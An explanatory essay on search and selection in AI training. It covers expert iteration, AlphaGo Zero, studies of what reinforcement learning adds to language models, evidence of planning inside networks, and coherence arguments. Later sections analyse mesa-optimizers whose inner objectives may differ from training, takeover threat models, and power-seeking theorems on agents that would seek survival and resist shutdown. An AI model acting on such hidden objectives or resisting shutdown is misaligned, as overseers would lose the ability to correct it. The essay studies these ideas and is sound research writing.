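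Training can also transfer credit from the loop to the model. In the earlier programming example, the model passed the tests once in 1,000 tries, and a loop with 1,000 samples raised the success rate to 63%. Suppose engineers collect the programs that pass and train the model on them until a single sample succeeds 63% of the time. The model now supplies all 99.0 bits. The loop is no longer part of the system, so a replacement test can't measure its contribution, because the test measures only search that is still running.

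### Expert iteration

A system that repeats this cycle can go far beyond its starting point. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called the method expert iteration. It pairs a neural network, the apprentice, with a slower tree search, the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
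2. The expert searches for good moves in each position.
3. Training adjusts a new apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

Anthony and his co-authors used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They began with a search that had no learned knowledge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. They then trained a network on the moves this search chose in about 400,000 positions. The network picks a move without looking ahead, yet it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, so the two were about equally strong.

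They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the original in 97% of games. The network made searching about half as fast, but giving the original search twice as many simulations instead would have raised its win rate only to 56%.

The network's strength also depends on what it imitates. One version learned only which move the search chose, while another learned how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second had learned which mistakes were serious and which hardly mattered. It was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

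### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way in 2017. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes its successor, AlphaZero, as using the same kind of improvement by search. DeepMind (2017) started with a network that knew nothing about Go. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In each self-play game, a tree search guided by these outputs ran 1,600 simulations before every move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity, along with a small penalty on large parameters:

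(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and v is the network's prediction of it. The search gives each move a probability π, and the network gives it a probability p. The first part is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the rest is smallest when its move probabilities match those of the search. Go's rules determine who has won, so this loop's evaluator doesn't make mistakes.

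After 40 days and 29 million games, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared the full program with its network alone and with earlier versions of AlphaGo:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with tree search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
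| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Searching during play made the program much stronger. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used tree search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

The gap of 2,130 points therefore understates how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. Removing the tree search from the finished program eliminates the simulations during play, but the network still reflects the simulations run during training.

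Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred some corner sequences that professionals hadn't known.

### Whether trained language models solve anything new

Many researchers expected language models to go beyond their starting point in the same way. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the evaluator checks whether a math answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests.

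Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, solved the math problems used in its training:

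| Training steps | One attempt | At least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model's success rate on similar problems that it hadn't trained on rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

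These results suggest that training mostly builds into the model the selection that would otherwise happen outside it. With 256 attempts and a perfect check, the base model could already solve two thirds of the problems. Training moved part of that advantage into the model, raising the accuracy of a single unchecked answer from 9.9% to 42.5%, a gain of about 2.1 bits. This is still very useful to someone who can't check the answers.

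Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why AlphaGo Zero could go further. First, it chose from only a few hundred moves at each turn, while a language model can write practically any text, nearly all of which would be useless. Second, reinforcement learning can get started on a language model only because the base model already writes sensible answers, but this also makes the model unlikely to try anything very different. Training on answers from a stronger model, known as distillation, did let models solve problems that their base models couldn't.

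The base model can't be an absolute limit, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. They claim that the base model is a limit within the number of attempts anyone could realistically make.

### Lucky answers and longer training

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that many attempts give a base model more chances to do this by luck. They had another model judge the reasoning several times and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems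 up to 1,024 attempts. It showed no advantage on Minerva, a set with many physics problems, and little on two easier sets.

Training can improve reasoning even when only the final answer is checked. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. If a fifth of the attempts are sound, 26% of all attempts get the right answer. Sound attempts do much better than that average and flawed ones do worse, so training favors sound reasoning. However, it also rewards flawed reasoning that happens to give the right answer.

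Luck is unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess would rarely pass all the tests. They also read the base model's reasoning for 25 school math problems that it seldom solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Wen and colleagues' judge was a small reasoning model, so it may have made mistakes or been biased toward the kind of reasoning that trained models produce.

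The developers of ProRL, a 2025 training method, suggested instead that earlier experiments were too short and covered too few kinds of problems. ProRL trains models for much longer and on more varied tasks. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that includes four of ProRL's developers, later checked its results question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. A later version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388.

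The results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of the puzzles with one attempt and its base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On three other kinds of puzzles, an earlier ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. So the training did let the model solve some new problems within a realistic number of attempts, but the model lost more problems than it gained.

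### Why training loses solutions

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) traces many of the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably raise its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The training can also push the model towards fewer kinds of solutions, which may hurt it on other problems.

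A 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 20 passes through a set of math problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two harder sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Failing 256 times shows only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%, so the base model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems with more attempts.

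Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO can't learn from such problems, but their method can, because it makes the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others. With 256 attempts, the resulting model beat the base model on the harder sets. With a refined version of the method, the model solved 19 of the 30 2025 AIME problems, compared with the base model's 16, and also did better with one attempt. On three other sets, it matched or slightly beat the base model with 256 attempts. The usual loss therefore seems to come from the standard recipe, at least for a model of this size.

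Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an answer where a model misses solutions it could find earlier in training. They used Countdown, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a small model's success rate with one attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

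Training had mostly changed how the model began its solutions. When Zhou and Li gave the model only the first number and operation of valid solutions at the end of training, its rate of completing them rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same kind of help at step 50, the rate was only 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing many solutions that it had almost stopped starting on its own.

Even so, with 256 attempts per problem, the fully trained model solved 38.5% of the Countdown problems, compared with 22.8% for the base model. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that training taught the model new arithmetic. Some of the improvement may come from writing the answer where the checker can read it.

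By 2026, the two sides had moved closer together. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection when the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behavior on problems just beyond its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the selection view, at least for arithmetic. It finds that training changes how likely different outputs are without reshaping the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

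Yue and colleagues seem to be mostly right about what standard training does, but not about what reinforcement learning could do. The experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters. To test a leading company's best model the same way, outsiders would need the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release.

### Proposing, checking and backtracking in one answer

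Training can also teach a model how to search. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving their final answer, and the trace often includes several attempts at the problem.

Yue and colleagues print an example of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solving a math problem. The model is given how many of a town's 900 residents own each of four things, how many own exactly two of them, and how many own exactly three, and has to find how many own all four. Its first attempt gives a negative number. The model writes that a number of residents can't be negative and starts over. Its next attempt ends in the false equation 900 = 1,924, so it tries a different approach and gets 73, which is right.

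The example also supports Wen and colleagues' concern about lucky answers. In the final attempt, the model adds up the four groups and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out. Yue and colleagues had picked this trace by hand as an example of correct reasoning.

In this trace, the same model acts as generator, evaluator and outer loop. It proposes an approach, checks the result against common sense and decides to start again. The search is not a separate part that an engineer could remove, as she could a script that draws samples and keeps the best. She could limit the length of the trace or delete the sentence that rejects the negative number, but either change would also affect everything the model writes afterwards.

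The trace also mixes control with selection, because the model can abandon a whole attempt partway through its answer. Failed attempts stay in the text and can guide later ones, so the attempts aren't independent samples and the factor-of-n limit on best-of-n doesn't apply to them.

This base model could already backtrack, but reinforcement learning can make reasoning traces longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, gave longer answers as training went on, without being instructed to. Wen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning reaches the right answer more often, so training favors it. In AlphaGo Zero, people wrote the tree search, and training improved the network that guided it. In a reasoning model, training also affects when the model checks a result and when it gives up on an approach.

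### Mesa-optimizers and learned shortcuts

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training, even if the model did well throughout training.

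Programmers wrote the search in the full AlphaGo Zero program, so training didn't produce it. The program's network is a better candidate for a mesa-optimizer, though it may only have learned which moves the search tends to choose. The Hex network must have learned a similar shortcut, because it played as well as a search with 10,000 simulations per move, and a single pass through the network does far too little computation to run that many.

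A shortcut and a search can make the same moves in familiar positions, much as an organism that follows cues can behave like one that maximizes its fitness. They can choose different moves when the situation changes. Suppose we change the rules so that the player who connects two sides of the board loses instead of winning. Once we change only the rule that scores finished games, a search program will look for ways to lose under the old rules. A network that has learned which moves usually win would keep playing them until someone retrained it.

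Hubinger and colleagues thought training might favor mesa-optimizers because a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact way to produce good behavior in many situations. A short program can find good moves in any position, while a list of all those moves would be impossibly long.

Skeptics object that a short program can be very slow. The shortest program for sorting a deck of cards might shuffle it repeatedly until the cards are in order. Human programmers like short programs because they are easier to write and understand, but training favors whatever performs best with a fixed amount of computation per output. Any computation spent on comparing bad moves could have gone into a better first guess. On this view, training is more likely to produce a large collection of rules of thumb than a search procedure.

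One reply is that good search doesn't have to try many candidates. People solving a hard problem may consider only a few dozen possibilities, because they break the problem into parts and use what they know to rule out most options. A network could similarly combine learned rules of thumb with a little search, and it may need to if its tasks vary too much for any fixed set of rules to cover. The skeptics' argument is strongest for a network that has to answer in one pass. A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers, which gives it far more computation and a place to record failed attempts.

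### Evidence of search inside networks

Neither argument can show what a particular network does, so researchers have looked inside some. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a top chess program, without its tree search. Using puzzle-like positions in which the network finds a single best line of play, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the network's internal values and predict the move the player should make after the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time.

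A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Jenner and colleagues also altered the internal values for one square at a time. Altering the values for certain squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it could do so along one promising line without comparing it with others. In a 2025 follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz reported signs that the same network considers alternative lines, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

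There is stronger evidence of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Its network processes each position three times before every move. The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent expected to step there or push a box from there, and in which direction.

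Together, the probes' readings showed a planned route, which the network extended and revised as it ran. When the researchers changed the internal values to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it. The agent began to form these plans at about the same stage of training as it began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving. Its planning resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

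In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some of the network's internal values store the direction in which to push a box from each square, and learned connections extend these paths step by step. The network also learned a form of backtracking without being programmed to do so. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.

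Language models can also plan within a single pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line.

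When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for a different word, the model wrote a line that led up to that word in about 70% of tests across 25 poems. The model had therefore prepared at least two possible endings and shaped the line to fit the one it used, though it planned only a few words ahead.

The Sokoban agent comes closest to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it builds plans, drops parts that fail and acts on the result. But these experiments changed the agent's plans, not its objective. To show that it is a mesa-optimizer, researchers would also have to find where the network represents what counts as a good plan, change that representation, and see the agent search for a different kind of solution.

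## Whether coherence arguments apply to a model inside a loop

Finding out what a network represents is slow, and some writers on AI risk have tried to infer the goals of advanced systems without looking inside them. They argue that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off, so a sufficiently capable agent won't have them. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses this reasoning to explain how we could know, before anyone has seen an advanced AI, that it would reason in probabilities.

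### A three-step money pump

Suppose a trader prefers a quince to an apple, a pear to a quince, and an apple to a pear, and will pay a cent for each swap she likes. She starts with an apple, pays a cent for a quince, another for a pear, and a third to get an apple back, which leaves her three cents poorer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses the same three fruits and adds that money can buy fruit, so she has lost something she wanted.

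Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument that people build on such examples. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Supposedly, theorems prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can describe it as maximizing expected utility. Maximizing expected utility means giving every outcome a number, weighting the numbers by probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. The argument's other premise is that advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, and its conclusion is that they will be expected-utility maximizers. Writers who accept this often predict that such systems will seek resources and resist shutdown.

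### Who trades and who pays

The fruit trader has the preferences, makes the swaps and pays for them. In an AI system, these roles can belong to different parts.

Suppose a coding model prefers version B of a function to version A, version C to B, and A to C. A harness repeatedly prompts the model to improve the current version, and each rewrite costs the customer a cent. After three rewrites, the code is back to version A and the customer has paid three cents. The model proposed the changes and the harness accepted them, but the customer bore the loss. Unless the model also prefers that the customer spend less, its own strategy isn't dominated.

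The customer could have the model retrained, or she could add a line to the harness that stops the loop when an old version returns. That line ends the waste without changing the model's preferences. The pressure to avoid waste therefore applies to the system she pays for, and it may or may not affect the model.

A numerical scorer would also solve her problem. Suppose a fixed set of tests gives version A 70 points, B 80 and C 75, and the harness accepts a rewrite only if it scores higher than the current version. The harness accepts the change from A to B, rejects the change from B to C, and stays at B. The harness can never cycle, whatever the scores are, because if C scores higher than B and B higher than A, C must also score higher than A. The combined system's choices among these versions are transitive even though the model's preferences are cyclic.

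This works only if each version gets the same score every time. If the scorer is a language model whose ratings vary between calls, the harness can still return by chance to a version it had already replaced. The model also still determines which candidates exist, so if it never writes version B, the system settles for C.

Transitive choices are also not enough for expected-utility maximization. Suppose a scorer rates each gamble by its worst possible result. It ranks a certain $10 above a certain $5. But if a coin flip decides whether the money is paid, both gambles score zero, because both can end with nothing. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers $10 to $5 would also prefer the coin flip for $10 to the coin flip for $5.

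### A judge that compares pairs

Many systems have no numerical score and instead use a judge that picks the better of two answers. This can bring the cycles back. Suppose a judge has three answers to compare and ranks them on three criteria:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Answer B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Answer C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

For each pair of answers, the judge picks the one that does better on more criteria. B beats A on clarity and brevity, C beats B on accuracy and brevity, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. The ranking on each criterion is consistent, but the judge's choices form a cycle.

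Suppose a loop's comparisons among three answers are cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the loop compares two answers and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the order of the comparisons determines the result regardless of quality. If rejected answers can keep challenging the current one, the loop never settles and uses three comparisons each time it returns to the same answer. This is a money pump in which the loss is computing time. The same can happen if a model with cyclic preferences acts as the judge.

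One remedy is to add up each answer's ranks. Every total is six, so the loop can keep its current answer. Another is to train a reward model on the comparisons and use its scores. Either method makes the choices transitive, but you can no longer tell from the numbers that the criteria disagreed.

In these examples, the selection rule matters more for consistency than the model's preferences do. The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn made a similar point about people in 1994, arguing that rational-choice explanations work best where institutions constrain what people can choose. The philosopher Andy Clark took a similar view in 1997. A company that keeps selling below cost eventually goes bankrupt, whatever its managers are thinking, while a shopper can be inconsistent for years. On this view, when a rational-choice explanation succeeds, we may learn more about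 the setting than about anyone's mind. Gode and Sunder's results with random traders also suggest this.

### Committees and markets without a utility function

A group can even avoid exploitation without having one consistent goal. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes a committee that changes its pizza order only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the other's topping is included. The committee will move from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both. But it won't swap one topping for the other, because the member who would lose their topping objects.

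Nobody can get this committee to trade in a circle, yet no utility function describes its choices. If mushrooms had higher utility than pepperoni, the committee would swap pepperoni for mushrooms. If the two had equal utility, it would swap for a one-cent discount. It refuses both swaps because it prefers to keep whichever topping it has.

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if it lowers no member's utility. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizza order.

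Wentworth's main example is a market. Suppose Ann keeps 80% of her money in shares and Ben keeps 20% of his. With $100 each, they hold $100 in shares between them. If Ann later has $150 and Ben $50, they hold $130. Prices and total wealth can be the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only those can't find one utility function that explains both portfolios. The difference comes from how the wealth is divided, which Wentworth calls hidden state. Ann and Ben can each still refuse any deal that would leave them worse off.

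A veto on losses doesn't guarantee that a group gets everything it could, as Tubaro's badly paired market showed. The same would be true of an AI system in which one model writes code, another can block it for security reasons, and a program enforces a budget. Such a system may be hard to exploit even if it pursues no single goal, but it may also reject a plan that would have suited all three parts.

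### Are there any coherence theorems?

The pizza committee's preferences are incomplete, because it neither prefers one topping nor is indifferent between them. Thornley builds his case against coherence arguments on this possibility. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that we can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

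- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix each with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gambles on X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

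The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Thornley reviews the other theorems people cite and finds that none shows that an agent who violates the conditions can be exploited. Some concern only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem deals with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments for the conditions, and they need assumptions of their own.

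Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent always has to choose something, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

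Philosophers have proposed a money pump for such gaps in preference. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar, and we offer the album in exchange for both. It has no preference between the two options, so it may accept. We then offer the egg alone in exchange for the album, and it may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. He proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one. If every later option would be worse than one available now, the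 agent would foresee this and take the better option. The same policy would stop the fruit trader, but only by making her refuse a swap she wants.

Critics replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that several real theorems connect sensible behavior with consistent preferences. That is partly a dispute about words. A more serious reply is that an agent with a gap in its preferences shouldn't mind which way we swap its goods, so we can always choose the direction that completes a cycle. But an agent with no preference between two things doesn't have to accept every swap, especially if it cares about the dollar it would lose. Others objected that an agent that has made enough choices and sticks to them will look as if its preferences were complete.

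Thornley's policy requires a record of what the agent has turned down. For a model inside a loop, the harness would usually have to supply this record. If someone deleted it, the same model could lose the dollar.

### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later reconsidered his own argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose the committee has mushrooms and can swap them for pepperoni, then swap the pepperoni for mushrooms plus a dollar, which both members want. The mushroom lover blocks the first swap, so they don't get the dollar. They could have got it by agreeing beforehand to make both swaps. Wentworth argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make such agreements, and that the agreements make their preferences complete. If so, a committee of models might gradually turn into something with one utility function.

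Thornley replies, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents*, that this follows only if the members judge each trade separately and block any that makes one of them worse off at that moment. A committee that plans ahead could accept both swaps and still have no preference between mushrooms and pepperoni. His reply seems logically right, but it doesn't settle whether real systems would make such agreements anyway. That may depend on whether their designers let the parts bargain.

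### Consistent behavior without a goal

Rohin Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even a system that maximizes expected utility may not have a goal in the ordinary sense. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, because we can always invent one that gives a value of 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. A program that prints the digits of pi maximizes a utility function that gives a value of 1 to printing those digits, but it isn't trying to bring anything about.

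We can defend the fruit trader in the same way. If she values the experience of swapping an apple for a quince, then a pear, then an apple, she has paid three cents for something she wanted. Calling her exploited assumes that she cares only about which fruit she ends up with.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to look for that connection is to check whether a utility function predicts what a system would do in other situations. A function invented to fit one run of a program is useless for predicting the next. If a simple function, such as one that counts apples, correctly predicts the system's behavior across many situations, it tells us something about the system.

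Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence puts pressure on systems to become goal-directed, which is a weaker conclusion than the original one. This pressure doesn't always succeed. AI Impacts points out that being vulnerable to manipulation doesn't by itself make an agent change. Without outside intervention, the agent would at least have to notice the flaw in its preferences, which can be difficult. Training is an outside intervention, so it can change a model that hasn't noticed the flaw.

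### Training out the waste

The strongest reason to expect coherence in the model itself is that training can make its decisions more consistent. Yudkowsky made this case in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. His example is an agent that trades five apples on Monday for something it trades for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples. An outer optimizer that trains the agent out of this makes its separate decisions slightly more consistent with each other. After enough such corrections, the agent may act almost like an expected-utility maximizer without having any internal part that enforces consistency.

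For example, suppose a model being trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a trading task that starts with five apples. In four attempts it keeps all five, and in the other four it goes round the cycle and ends with four apples. If the score is the final number of apples, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The attempts that kept all the apples have an advantage of 1 and the others have −1, so training makes the wasteful trades less likely.

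This argument avoids the earlier problem of who bears the loss. The model doesn't have to care about apples, because the evaluator counts them and the training program changes the model. The argument also doesn't depend on a theorem, since training only has to penalize the kinds of waste that come up.

Training can remove only the waste that the evaluator measures. If a coding task is scored only on whether the final program passes its tests, a model that needlessly rewrites a function three times gets the same score unless it runs out of time. A harness can also hide the waste. If a scorer rejects every pointless rewrite during training, the model's cyclic preferences never lower the result, but they may cause waste when someone uses the model without that harness.

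Whether coherence arguments apply also depends on the boundaries of a training task. Yudkowsky's agent trades on Monday and again on Tuesday. If these are separate tasks with separate scores, no score includes the whole loss. Training might then produce a model that is consistent within each task but has no preferences that hold across tasks.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a similar distinction. If a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and we move the lever six steps away, we expect the rat to walk six steps, so it is useful to say that the rat is aiming for the lever. A language model can likewise work towards whatever the user's prompt asks for and find ways around obstacles. The essay accepts that training encourages both behaviors. But the takeover stories it examines also need the model to have preferences about outcomes, and those preferences must stay the same in every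 context and extend beyond the current task. The essay doubts the arguments that models will have such preferences.

Longer tasks strengthen Yudkowsky's case, because a single score then covers more of the model's decisions. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Nate Soares claims that an AI's weakness at long projects and its lack of anything like desire are more or less the same fact. Models now work on one problem for hours, as Astra did on the Erdős problems, so his claim has become more relevant. One objection is that a system may be good at finding actions that would maximize X without wanting X. We could test this by asking the same system to maximize Y and checking whether it still works towards X. If it switches completely, the consistent aim in each run came from the prompt.

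*Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks why animals, people and large trained models aren't strongly coherent if coherence is so useful. It also calls for demonstrations that systems become more coherent with further training, though it presents the whole argument as low-confidence speculation. Animals don't settle the question, because natural selection may penalize some kinds of waste too weakly to remove them.

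A test for cycles could help show where the consistency comes from. An experimenter could give a model many sets of three options, ask it to choose within each pair, and count how often the choices form a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle in about a quarter of the sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. She would have to test the model outside its harness as well, because if a fixed scorer makes the choices and no scores are tied, the full system would never show a cycle, even if the model's own choices were random.

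## Power-seeking theorems and selection loops

Even if we knew that a system's choices were consistent, we wouldn't know what it would try to achieve. But we might still predict part of its behavior from instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as survival and resources, serve many different goals. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone switches it off. Stephen Omohundro made this argument informally in 2008, as did Nick Bostrom in 2012. In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved a version of it for agents that maximize reward perfectly, and Turner then extended it to many other ways of making decisions.

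### Three outcomes and six ways to value them

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, introduce the extended result with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, and picks the outcome with the highest value. He goes left and dies. But there are five other ways to assign the same three numbers:

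| Death | Cherry | Apple | Highest value | Chance of survival, best of two random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | 44% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | 44% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | 89% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | 89% |

Death is the best outcome in two of the six cases, and in the other four Pac-Man has to survive to get what he values most. Turner and Tadepalli describe survival as power-seeking because it keeps more outcomes available.

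### Retargetability

The theorem covers any procedure with a setting that someone can change, such as a utility function or a reward function. If the setting is θ, then p(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in set A. In the game, A contains only death, and a second set, B, contains the cherry and the apple.

A procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging its setting can make it favor B instead of A. It is n-retargetable if every setting that makes A more likely than B has n rearranged versions that make B more likely than A. The procedure must allow all these versions, and no two of the original settings may share one. Pac-Man's choice is 2-retargetable because we can swap the value of death with that of either fruit.

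The theorem states that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then the following holds for the rearranged versions θ′ of any setting:

(number of θ′ with p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)) ≥ n × (number of θ′ with p(A | θ′) > p(B | θ′))

The proof works by counting. Each setting that favors A is matched with n settings that favor B, and these B settings are all distinct, so at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. If going right led to 500 kinds of fruit, at least 500 times as many settings would favor survival as death.

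### No optimizing agent required

The proof doesn't require the procedure to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli show that the result also holds for an agent that always picks the worst outcome, and for one that picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold. It also holds for a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. It doesn't hold for a procedure that always picks death, because no setting can change what it picks.

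Their list also includes a form of best-of-n, which draws k outcomes uniformly at random and keeps the one with the highest value. The last column of the table shows Pac-Man's chance of survival with two draws. Survival is more likely than not in four of the six cases, as it is when Pac-Man always picks the best outcome.

With one draw, there is no selection, and the chance of survival is 67% in every row. The average over the six rows is 67% for any number of draws. Selection determines which rows favor survival, but it doesn't make survival more common overall. The average is above half only because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

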